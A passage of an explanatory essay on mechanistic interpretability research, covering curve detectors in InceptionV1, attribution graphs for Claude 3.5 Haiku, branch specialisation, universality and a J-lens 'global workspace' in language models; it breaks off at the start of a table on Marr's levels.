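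### How InceptionV1 detects curves

The group's most thorough study, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), examines ten neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. The researchers chose these neurons because curves are only slightly more complex than edges, which almost everyone agreed that networks detect. They hoped to persuade sceptics that networks detect at least curves as well.

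The network builds its curve detectors in stages. According to *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, the first layer consists mostly of Gabor filters, which respond to edges at particular angles, and colour-contrast detectors. Later layers combine edge detectors into line detectors, and line detectors into small early curve detectors. The full curve detectors in layer 3b draw mainly on these early curve and line detectors.

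A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each full one, with one weight for every relative position. If the two detectors respond to similar orientations, the positive weights form a curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. If they respond to opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. Small pieces of curve therefore excite the full detector where they line up along a larger curve, and inhibit it where they bend the opposite way.

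To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the curve passes through five grid positions. At each position, the full detector has a weight of 1 from the matching early detector and −1 from the opposing one. Its bias is −3. A complete arc activates the matching detector at all five positions, which gives 5 − 3 = 2, so the full detector fires. A fragment covering two positions gives 2 − 3 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. An arc that bends the other way and crosses two of the positions gives −2 − 3 = −5, which ReLU also turns into 0.

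The real weights are less regular, and they include many small ones whose role the researchers did not know. The grids also simplify slightly, because they multiply two steps of the network together and ignore the ReLU between them. But the pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the detector, so explaining one detector mostly explains the other nine.

#### The evidence that they detect curves

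Images generated to excite curve-detecting neurons contain curves, even when the program that makes the images has to produce a varied set. When researchers rotated a photograph that excited one detector, it gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started.

Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated one of the ten neurons, known as 3b:379. The images that activated it most strongly were nearly all curves in the right orientation. But the neuron fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most images that count as curves by Cammarata's labels activate it only slightly or not at all. The researchers therefore weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output, and by that measure curves and imperfect curves account for 55%.

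The researchers attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors. After labelling hundreds of curves, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could no longer judge the subtle cases. To check his labels, the researchers generated pictures from what each neuron in the previous layer had contributed to 3b:379. Faint curves appeared in many images that he had not labelled as curves, which suggested that the neuron was better at the task than he was. This evidence is weaker than the other evidence because the earlier neurons that matter most to 3b:379 also detect curves and lines, so a picture made from their contributions is likely to contain curves whether or not the original image does.

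Drawings gave the researchers more control, because they could set each curve's radius and orientation exactly. Simple drawn curves raised a neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference, and sharp angles excited the neuron less than smooth arcs did. But changes in orientation or curvature that a person could barely see moved the activation by several standard deviations. The neurons seem to detect curves, but not very robustly.

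#### Writing the weights by hand

A person who understands how a machine works should be able to build another one. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) applied this test to their account of how a network detects curves. They wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network according to the rules they had worked out, without copying the trained weights. The program set about 50,000 weights, across hundreds of neurons in five layers. The handmade detectors responded to drawn curves of various radii and orientations much as the originals did, though they handled colours and textures less well.

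It would be hard to pass this test by luck, but passing shows only that the rules are enough to produce curve detection. InceptionV1 could still detect curves differently, since two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, as the absolute-difference example showed. That is unlikely here because the researchers took the rules from InceptionV1's own weights. However, they left out many small weights, which could have effects that tests with drawn curves do not reveal.

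Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week studying the curve detectors, but it took months. They add that the basics were clear at first glance, and that this is usual. But a first glance can also be wrong. One neuron in the next layer looked like a curve detector with odd responses at two other angles, until photographs showed that it responded to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. By the time of the 2020 talk, the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, but Olah said then that no one completely understood any non-trivial network.

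### Circuits as a foundation for larger claims

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) admits that it is in many ways strange to start with the smallest parts when people's questions are about the whole. His main reason is that it is easy to find evidence for false claims about networks, because a big network does so much computation that some of it will correlate with almost any plausible hypothesis. Suppose a researcher expects an image classifier to have a dog-head detector in a certain layer, and trains a probe there to find it. That layer may only have separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. Together they predict dog heads very well, so the probe succeeds and the researcher wrongly concludes that the layer has a dog-head detector. Tracing the weights would show that the network combines the parts only in the next layer.

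Circuits would give interpretability what Olah calls an epistemic foundation. Mathematicians rarely reason from axioms and programmers rarely write assembly code, but with enough effort they can reduce a higher-level claim to that level and check it. Similarly, researchers could talk freely about a network's plans or large-scale organisation, as long as somebody could translate their claims into features and weights and check them. Olah expects most of the exciting work to happen at these higher levels once the foundation exists.

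Claims about circuits can serve as a foundation only if they are more certain than the claims built on them, and they are less certain than claims about assembly code. A processor's manual specifies exactly what each instruction does, whereas the claim that neuron 3b:379 detects curves summarizes experiments, some more convincing than others. Olah also had no example of someone breaking down a claim about a model's overall behaviour into claims about circuits. *Zoom In* had said only that this seemed possible with sufficient effort. The argument is stronger when the aim is to refute a claim. For example, a researcher needs to trace only a few weights to find out that the dog-head probe was wrong.

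Olah's most ambitious aim is to establish claims such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning normally deals in averages. A developer takes inputs x from some collection D and shows that the average error

E[error(x)], for x drawn from D

is small. The safety claim has a different form:

for every input x, the model does not deliberately deceive anyone on x.

It covers inputs that nobody has thought of, including ones unlike anything in D, so testing cannot establish it. Olah hopes that researchers could go through a complete list of a model's features from beginning to end. They might, for example, pick out every feature that could contribute to deception and use the weights to work out what can activate each one.

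To do this, they would have to undo superposition in the largest models. They would also have to define "deliberately", which Olah does not know how to do. A complete list of features would help only if each feature could be understood independently of the others, because even 100 on-or-off features have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Olah calls the plan "a vague, highly speculative idea" and thinks there is a significant chance it will not work.

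Olah is also wary of having AI systems do the analysis to speed it up. If people rely on one model to check whether another is safe, they need a reason to trust the first. He accepts that automation may be necessary, and would welcome a compromise in which people still verify the important parts.

### One prompt traced through a language model

In March 2025, Olah's team at Anthropic published its largest attempt to trace circuits in a language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

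#### Building the graph

The team considered the model's own neurons too mixed to serve as variables, so they trained a substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. Its units are the features. Each one reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the output of the neurons at that layer and every later one. If xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, the activations of the features there are

aˡ = JumpReLU(Wˡ xˡ)

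where JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero. The transcoder's estimate of what the neurons of layer l produce is a sum over the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷˡ = V¹ˡ a¹ + V²ˡ a² + … + Vˡˡ aˡ

Training adjusts the weights W and V to bring ŷˡ close to the neurons' real output, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The researchers trained 30 million features for Haiku, and perhaps a hundred of them are active at any one token.

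Replacing the neurons with the features gives the replacement model, which is far from a perfect copy. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest version for an 18-layer research model on prompts that the original predicted correctly but without high confidence. It chose the same next token as the original half the time. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add back the error at every layer and copy the original's attention patterns and scaling factors. The corrected version reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

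With all this held fixed, each feature's direct effect on another is linear. If feature s has activation aₛ and its weight to feature t is wₛₜ, the edge between them in the graph has the strength

Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

and the edges into t add up to its total input. This is gradient times input again, but between neighbouring steps inside the model. Suppose a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". Its edge is 2. If a "say a capital" feature adds 1.5, the total is 3.5, and the graph shows how much came from where.

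The result is an attribution graph, with nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A program removes the nodes that matter least to the output, and can usually remove nine tenths of the graph's nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The researchers then read passages of text that activate each remaining feature, label it, and group features with similar meanings by hand.

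#### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have first identified the state as Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

The graph contained both a chain from Dallas through Texas to Austin and direct positive connections from Dallas to Austin. In the chain, the features for "capital" acted partly through other features that promote the name of some capital city.

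A graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it against the original. They had fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects. They pushed one group of features at a time below zero and measured how the others changed. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and did not affect "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

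They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find out which features stand for California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". For some other swaps, they had to activate the new features more strongly, notably when the new place was not a US state.

The swap is the most convincing of these tests, because the graph had predicted one specific wrong answer and the original model gave it. Some of the other agreement is weaker evidence, because the way the researchers intervene guarantees that certain effects on nearby features match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Even the swap does not measure how much of the normal answer depends on the Texas step and how much on the direct route.

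#### How often it works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are the successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Ameisen and colleagues describe several failures of the method. It takes attention patterns as given, so it cannot show why the model moved information from one place to another. For example, one prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it misses the interesting step, in which the model attends to the word that followed "Aunt" last time. Researchers had already explained that step in small models using methods from 2021. In another case, a prompt disguised a request for malware with scrambled letters. Nearly everything on the prompt's tokens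 was error, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused.

Broader evidence suggests that the graphs roughly reflect the original model. When the researchers ablated one feature and measured the effect on another, the effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the strength of influence shown in the graph. But when they disturbed the substitute model and the original in the same way, the difference between the two grew with every layer.

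Attribution graphs are a less secure foundation than the work on curve detectors. Cammarata and colleagues read InceptionV1's own weights and gave an account that applied to every image, whereas an attribution graph describes a substitute model on a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues treat these graphs as a source of hypotheses, which is even further from the claims about all behaviour that Olah hoped for. They say that finding nothing wrong would only modestly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous, because the method could easily miss a problem.

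Another argument for working from the bottom up is that it can give researchers hypotheses they had not thought of. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", researchers expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise its rhymes at the end of a line. But in a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active before the second line began. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They found such planned words in about half of the poems they looked at. They could have tested for this planning with a probe, but only if they had already suspected it.

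### Successors since 2025

Anthropic's team soon worked on two of the weaknesses. In July 2025, it published a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and include them in attribution graphs. The team also published a toy model of how transcoders come to misrepresent a network's mechanism. Both appeared in its *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace circuits through a language model's own neurons instead of a substitute, so they don't need to train a transcoder. On a standard test of whether verbs agree with their subjects, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. They also repeated the task of going from a city to the capital of its state. Small groups of neurons carried out single steps, such as going from city to state, and the researchers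 could change the answer by adjusting those neurons.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* six years earlier, wants the field to return to this way of working. He argues that researchers were too quick to conclude that networks tangle unrelated concepts together, and that AI agents can now run large numbers of experiments on neurons and circuits. If he is right, much of the machinery of replacement models was unnecessary. Researchers still dispute whether neurons are good enough variables, but their number is a problem either way. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

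The Jacobian lens simplifies reverse-engineering by leaving out part of the task. In the software comparison, it shows what some of the variables hold but not the instructions that connect them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. It sorts a layer's activations into clusters, calculates a separate average for each, and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

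The weights between features may be hard to interpret even when the features have been identified correctly. Features affect one another through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so their directions overlap. If three features share a two-dimensional stream, with directions 120 degrees apart, a value of 1 written along one direction reads as −0.5 along each of the other two. These negative values result only from the shortage of dimensions, though they look like inhibition. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the weights between features join pairs that were never active together in millions of tokens. Anyone who read the weights like a program would find instructions that the model never uses, or that make it slightly worse. In their single-layer transformer, Turner and colleagues are trying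 to distinguish these weights from useful ones by measuring how much each weight affects the output and whether it helps.

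## The comparison with anatomy, and the search for larger structures

An account of ten curve detectors, or of one prompt about Dallas, covers a tiny part of a network. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) wrote that if interpretability is an "anatomy of neural networks", most research on circuits had studied "tiny little veins". Anatomists usually discuss larger structures, such as the heart or the respiratory system, and Voss and colleagues asked whether networks contain anything comparable.

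Olah, one of the co-authors, quoted the passage again two years later in *Interpretability Dreams* and developed the idea further. He was responding to the worry that nobody can study a large model neuron by neuron, which wouldn't be necessary if the model's features form larger structures. He also listed anatomy among the sciences that study on a large scale what another science, such as molecular biology, studies on a small one. He thinks a good small-scale theory should predict where the large-scale theory fails, as when a gas condenses and stops obeying the gas law. His one example of a link between the scales in neural networks was induction heads, the pairs of attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. They can cause a visible bump in the curve that tracks a language model's error during training.

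The same group used other images from biology to make different claims. *Zoom In* had called the study of circuits a "cellular biology of deep learning", treating features as the basic units of networks, as cells are of organisms. The image of the microscope refers to the instrument used to study networks. Voss and colleagues say they discovered branch specialisation only because one of them, Ludwig Schubert, had built an early version of Microscope, a tool for browsing a layer's neurons. Lindsey and colleagues used just "biology" in the title of their 2025 paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anatomy is more specific than any of these because it concerns arrangement. A body has parts at several scales, each part does something for the whole, and the plan is much the same from one member of a species to the next.

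### Branches that specialise

A branch is a sequence of layers that has no access to what parallel layers compute until the paths rejoin. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that arguably started the current era of deep learning, had two branches in its first two layers because its designers had divided the work between two graphics processors. They noticed that the first-layer neurons had separated by type during training, with black-and-white edge detectors (Gabor filters) in one branch and detectors for broad areas of colour in the other. AlexNet also splits its later layers, but there Voss and colleagues saw only dozens of small clusters, which they could not confidently distinguish from patterns in noise.

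InceptionV1 has clearer cases of related neurons grouped in one branch. Most of its layers have four parallel branches with filters of different sizes, the largest being 5 by 5. In layer 3a, the 5 by 5 branch has 32 of the 256 neurons, including all nine of the layer's detectors for black-and-white versus colour. In layer 3b, it has 96 of the 480 neurons, including all 30 curve-related ones, such as detectors for circles, spirals and S-shapes.

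Voss and colleagues put the odds of this happening by chance at less than 1 in 10⁸ for the first case and 1 in 10²⁰ for the second. If each detector lands on a random neuron, independently of the others, the probabilities are

(32/256)⁹ = (1/8)⁹ ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻⁹

(96/480)³⁰ = (1/5)³⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻²¹

Two detectors cannot occupy the same neuron, so the exact probability for the nine colour detectors is a little lower, about 1 in 400 million. A more serious problem is that the researchers chose their categories after looking at the neurons. If they could have picked any of 1,000 categories in any of four branches, they would have had 4,000 chances to find a coincidence. The probability of finding one as unlikely as the first would still be at most 4,000 × 7.5 × 10⁻⁹, or about 3 in 100,000.

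The assumption of independence matters more. Similar detectors use similar inputs, and if something in training places all nine as a group, the chance that the group ends up in that branch is 1 in 8. The tiny probabilities therefore show that related detectors cluster, but not why.

Voss and colleagues suspect a feedback loop. If the first half of a branch happens to start with slightly more colour detectors than its neighbours, the second half can build colour features more easily than other kinds, which in turn leads training to form more colour detectors in the first half.

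Filter size may also contribute to the clustering, since curve detectors may need larger filters, but it is unlikely to be the only cause. Voss and colleagues point out that layers 3a and 3b are adjacent and contain fairly similar features at the same scale. If only filter size mattered, curve detectors should also have clustered in the 5-by-5 branch of 3a, and colour detectors in the 5-by-5 branch of 3b. AlexNet is a clearer case because its two branches had filters of the same size.

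### The same division without branches

AlexNet's split between colour and black-and-white reappeared whenever the researchers retrained the network. It also appeared when they divided the first few layers of other architectures in two, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual objects. Voss and colleagues therefore wondered whether networks without branches already contain the division, and branches only make it visible.

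To find out, they took the weights W between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. They ignored the signs, since an inhibitory connection is still a connection, and applied a singular value decomposition:

|W| = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term pairs a pattern u across the neurons of the first layer with a pattern v across those of the second, and σ measures how much of the weights between the layers the pair accounts for. The largest term comes first. In a toy case, each layer has one colour neuron and one black-and-white neuron, and each neuron connects only to its own kind, with a weight of 4 for colour and 2 for black-and-white. Then u₁ is (1, 0), which picks out the colour neuron, and u₂ is (0, 1), which picks out the black-and-white neuron.

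In the real network, the first pattern separated colour from black-and-white. The second seemed to follow frequency, or how fine a pattern a neuron responds to. This suggested that a network with more than two branches would also divide by frequency. Voss and colleagues trained a small network with four branches in its first layer, and the branches specialised in fine black-and-white patterns, medium patterns that were mostly black-and-white, medium colour patterns and coarse colour patterns. This correct prediction is better evidence than the odds, because the categories were set before the experiment. But it concerns only one small model and the layer whose features researchers know best.

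Olah conceded in 2023 that the main result was not very satisfying, because it requires a network with built-in branches and does not hold in later layers. He blamed superposition, which would tend to scatter related features. He found the unbranched experiment more promising because it mapped neurons along several dimensions at once.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, returned to the later layers with sparse autoencoders, a method for undoing superposition that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features. Bozoukov then measured how much of each feature lay in the neurons of each branch. In layer 4d, many features for parts of animals had 40% to 60% of their weight in the 5-by-5 branch, which has about an eighth of the layer's neurons. In layers 4b and 4c, the same branch favoured animals facing a particular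 way or standing on one side of the picture.

The later layers specialise, but less strictly than layer 3b, where all the curve detectors were in one branch. Bozoukov gives examples rather than a full catalogue, so it is unclear how typical they are. His results also bear on the question of filter size, because colour features in layer 4d were mostly in a branch with 1-by-1 filters, whereas the detectors for black-and-white versus colour in layer 3a were all in the 5-by-5 branch.

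*Branch Specialization* includes a comment by Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, two neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh. They compare the branches with the brain's two visual streams, one of which identifies objects while the other represents where they are. They write that many neuroscientists would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental instructions. The networks specialised without such instructions, which suggests that whatever separates the pathways in the first place may be what matters. This does not show that specialisation arises the same way in brains. Nolan and Hawes list major differences between brains and the networks, including that the brain tunes the responses of individual neurons differently from circuit to circuit.

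### Families of features

Networks may also have organization that does not depend on where features are located. Features often come in families whose members differ in one variable. The ten curve detectors, for example, differ in orientation. Olah compares such a network to a large database, which people can understand despite its millions of entries because the entries share a structure.

The variable that distinguishes the members of a neuron family can be abstract. Olah cites neurons in language models that respond to a particular token in a particular language. If a model had such neurons for 10,000 tokens in each of ten languages, two variables would describe 100,000 neurons. He expects similar families for emotions and for prominent people, but his best evidence came from image models. Families may also be irregular, so a researcher who describes most of a family's members correctly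 can still miss an important exception.

### Comparative anatomy

Universality is the hypothesis that different networks learn similar features and circuits. If it holds, studying one network would help researchers understand others, just as a medical student who has dissected one body knows roughly where to find the liver in the next. Olah repeats a thought experiment from *Zoom In* in which every species has a completely unrelated anatomy. People in that world would probably study only humans and a few domestic animals. Similarly, if universality is false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models "and hope they stop changing every year". If it is true in the strongest sense, they could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features.

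When judging similarity, researchers have to match neurons by what they respond to and how they connect, because a neuron's position in an ordinary layer carries no information. Exchanging two neurons, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs exactly the same, so a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orders. Branches restrict these exchanges because a neuron cannot move to another branch without losing its connections, which makes specialisation easy to see there.

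There is fairly good evidence that different image classifiers learn similar features in their early layers. Gabor filters appear consistently across models, and AlexNet's division of features between branches persisted when the architecture and data changed. Voss and colleagues had the impression that branches for curves were common, but they had carefully examined only the one in InceptionV1. In 2023 Olah thought universality was likely to hold "to at least some extent". Shared features would not establish a shared anatomy, because two networks can combine the same features differently.

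### A shared workspace in language models

Transformers have no branches like AlexNet's. Their layers all add to one running sum, the residual stream. But Voss and colleagues argued that such layers can partly act as parallel branches, and saw signs of specialisation in very deep image networks of this type. Anthropic's researchers found the best candidate for an organ in a language model by taking a theory about the human brain and looking for its counterpart in Claude.

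According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors that run unconsciously and in parallel. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all the processors can read it. People can report this information, hold it in mind and reason with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, presents evidence that language models have something with similar functions. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

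#### How the J-lens works

The researchers started from reportability. They wanted to find what a model is in a position to say, whether or not it says it, and built the Jacobian lens for this purpose. For each layer the lens is a matrix J, which holds the average effect that small changes there have on the final layer, and the researchers calculated it from 1,000 prompts. To read an activation h, they compute

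lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where norm rescales the vector, W is the model's own output matrix, which gives every token a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

The older logit lens leaves out J and applies the model's output step directly, which can go wrong. Suppose a toy model's vectors have two numbers, its later layers swap them, and its output step scores the word "spider" by the second number. A middle-layer activation of (3, 0) scores 0 for "spider" if read directly, but multiplying it by J gives (0, 3), which scores 3. The middle-layer direction that stands for "spider" is therefore (1, 0). Gurnee and colleagues call such directions J-lens vectors.

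Researchers can also edit an activation, for example to replace "spider" with "ant". They measure how much of the activation lies along each word's J-lens vector, swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant".

A model's vocabulary has far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so almost any activation can be written as a combination of J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built by adding positive multiples of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in a layer's activations.

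#### What the workspace does

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the model answered "6". Such swaps produced the predicted answer for 70% of 50 similar prompts in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and for 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so it is unlikely that the swap worked only because the vector for "spider" already contained some "8".

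Another test used 90 prompts and a representation of each concept that the researchers had derived without the J-lens. Only 10% to 15% of each representation lay inside the J-space, yet swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest of the representation changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

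The same edit, replacing "France" with "China", changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such questions, the standard swap worked in 76 of 192 trials and a doubled swap worked in 101. The swap failed mostly where the original concept had barely appeared in the J-lens.

The model does much of its work without the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In a broader test, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. With the widest range, the model's score on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but it could still judge sentiment and answer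 multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

#### Whether it is an organ

Unlike a brain region, the J-space is only partly confined to one location. The J-lens produces little readable output in the first third of the layers. The next band contains lasting, abstract concepts, and the last few layers mostly represent the next word. Gurnee and colleagues call these bands sensory, workspace and motor. They admit that they drew the later boundary somewhat after the fact, and that the J-lens may be bad at reading early layers.

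Lesions at different depths of the workspace band have different effects. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Anthropic ran after Dehaene and Naccache suggested a test of deliberate control. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the vector for "France" from the early workspace layers barely affected the first task but made the model fail the second about five times as often. Removing it from the late layers made the model less likely to say "France" in either task.

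Some attention heads also seem to specialise in carrying J-space content from one token's position to another. Gurnee and colleagues ranked the heads in the workspace layers by how strongly and faithfully they copy this content, then switched off the top 1%. The model had reported a concept planted in its activations in 54% of trials, and this fell to 9%. Its most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when the researchers switched off randomly chosen heads. This is the most organ-like finding in the paper because it identifies components with a particular job. But the researchers chose the 1% cut-off, and it may not mark a natural boundary.

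Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see many parallels with the brain but point to a basic difference in anatomy. Their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long-distance connections, whereas the J-space is a set of directions across ordinary neurons that also carry everything else.

In the same collection of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues distinguish three claims. The first is that a model has some representations that it can report and reason with. The second is that these form a single connected stream, with shared rules for what enters it. The third is that the stream links specialised modules, as the theory says it does in the brain. Butlin and his colleagues find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. Nobody has shown that the modules exist, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Butlin and his colleagues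 also warn that J-lens vectors may have wide effects partly because the method selects directions with large effects. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects more harshly that the paper drops most of the requirements for a workspace that don't naturally accompany reportability.

Neel Nanda's commentary gives an engineering reason to expect a shared format, without appealing to the brain. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball, Chicago and much else before it is clear which fact will be needed. Many later circuits may use "basketball", so it is efficient to write it in one standard direction that all of them can read. A concept that one circuit passes to only one other doesn't need the standard direction, which would explain why so much lies outside the J-space. If this is right, the J-space is less like an organ than a format that many circuits share.

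#### The workspace in another company's model

Nanda and his students also tested the workspace on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from a different developer. This was one of the few direct tests of universality at this scale. Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The bands of layers also appeared, but they were messier, and there were four or five instead of three. Experiments on how the model represents words across languages worked, but those on planned rhymes and mental arithmetic failed, perhaps because of experimental errors or because Qwen is the weaker model. In the two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the results gave no clear sign of an intermediate step.

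Nanda considers the core claims replicated but doubts that all the finer details carry over. That is close to the middle case in *Zoom In*, where some lessons transfer between models and researchers have to learn others afresh. The J-lens complicates the comparison because it can show only concepts that have their own token, and Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases. Nanda's group found a token for "what does it mean" active in ambiguous sentences. They suspect that English-language models have the same concept but no single token for it, so the J-lens can't show it.

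### How far the comparison holds

The comparison with anatomy has helped researchers decide where to look. It led Voss and colleagues from studying single neurons to studying groups of them, and Anthropic's team used the related comparison with the brain to list specific properties to test. They found several of these properties in networks. Networks have structure at more than one scale, and some of that structure recurs.

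The comparison is weakest where it implies that a network's parts can be separated. A surgeon can remove a kidney because it has a boundary. AlexNet's branches have boundaries only because engineers built them in, and the J-space has none. When researchers remove J-lens vectors from an activation, they also remove part of anything that overlaps with those vectors. Even the layers, which are separate components, all read from and write to the same residual stream.

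Networks also lack a body plan in the biologist's sense. Human and bat forelimbs resemble each other because both species inherited them from a common ancestor. Two networks that different companies train from random weights have no common ancestor, so any likeness must come from similar data, tasks and architectures. Biologists would call this convergence, as with the eyes of octopuses and vertebrates. Convergence is a weaker basis than inheritance for expecting the same structure in another network, because a change in the data or design could remove its cause. The exception is a model made by further training an existing one, which can inherit its structure. Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space in a base model before the training that turned it into an assistant, so the assistant inherited it.

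In other respects networks are much easier to study than bodies. Brain-mapping projects have to reconstruct wiring from tissue, whereas a network's weights are all recorded. Dehaene and Naccache call the swapping of concepts an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscientists". Researchers can run the same network on the same prompt with and without an ablation, so they need no control group to allow for differences between individuals. All copies of a model are identical, so a finding about Claude Sonnet 4.5 applies to every copy in use. Dissecting one widely used network can therefore be worthwhile even if no other network resembles it.

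Such a finding loses much of its value when the developer replaces the model, which is why universality seemed so important in 2020. Faster methods reduce the problem. Gurnee and colleagues found that a J-lens computed from ten prompts works almost as well as one computed from 1,000. Nanda's group made one for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters from only four prompts, in about an hour on eight processors. At that speed researchers can examine each new model from scratch, and whether the same methods still work on it matters more than whether its anatomy matches the last one's.

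## The case for explaining a network at several levels

Vilas and colleagues argue that in much of the research on the insides of networks, researchers list the parts, show that some of them matter, and treat the list as the explanation. An anatomist could similarly map every chamber and vessel of a heart without working out that it pumps blood. Cognitive neuroscientists argued about the same problem for decades, and Vilas and colleagues think that AI researchers could save time by borrowing the results.

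### What the critics object to

Vilas and colleagues' first complaint is that researchers locate components without saying what those components do. In a typical study, researchers ablate or patch one component after another until a behaviour changes, then report the responsible component as the mechanism. Vague verbs can hide this omission. Saying that a neuron "encodes" the subject of a sentence doesn't explain what operation the neuron performs. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits process speech, but they understood each circuit's role better only after someone proposed a series of computational steps to look for. Vilas and colleagues suspect that a similar gap in understanding is why researchers had trouble editing facts in GPT models.

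They also object that researchers choose a level of abstraction without a reason. Researchers can describe the same network in terms of neurons, directions, attention heads or whole layers, and many studies use whichever unit an earlier study used. The smallest unit isn't automatically the best, and searching for explanations at that scale may be computationally infeasible in large models. In speech research, theory supplied a reason for the choice. Researchers had long supposed that the brain must cut a stream of sound into segments. To find out how, they studied the rhythms of whole groups of neurons and ignored the connections between single neurons, and this turned out to be more productive.

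Finally, Vilas and colleagues doubt that anyone can study a network "without a priori theories", as Olah proposed. A researcher who starts from the smallest parts still decides which parts to record, which inputs to try and which responses to count, and then interprets the results. These choices rest on assumptions, which nobody tests if they are left unstated. Bottom-up researchers also tend to start with small models and easy tasks, where their tools work, and hope that the methods will scale. The criticism about hidden assumptions is only partly fair to Olah and his colleagues, who published their main claims about features and circuits in 2020.

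### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed that a full explanation of any information-processing system must answer questions at three levels. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these levels with a cash register. The last column of the table applies them to a network that adds numbers on a clock face.

| Level | Question | Cash register | Network |
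|---|---|---|---|
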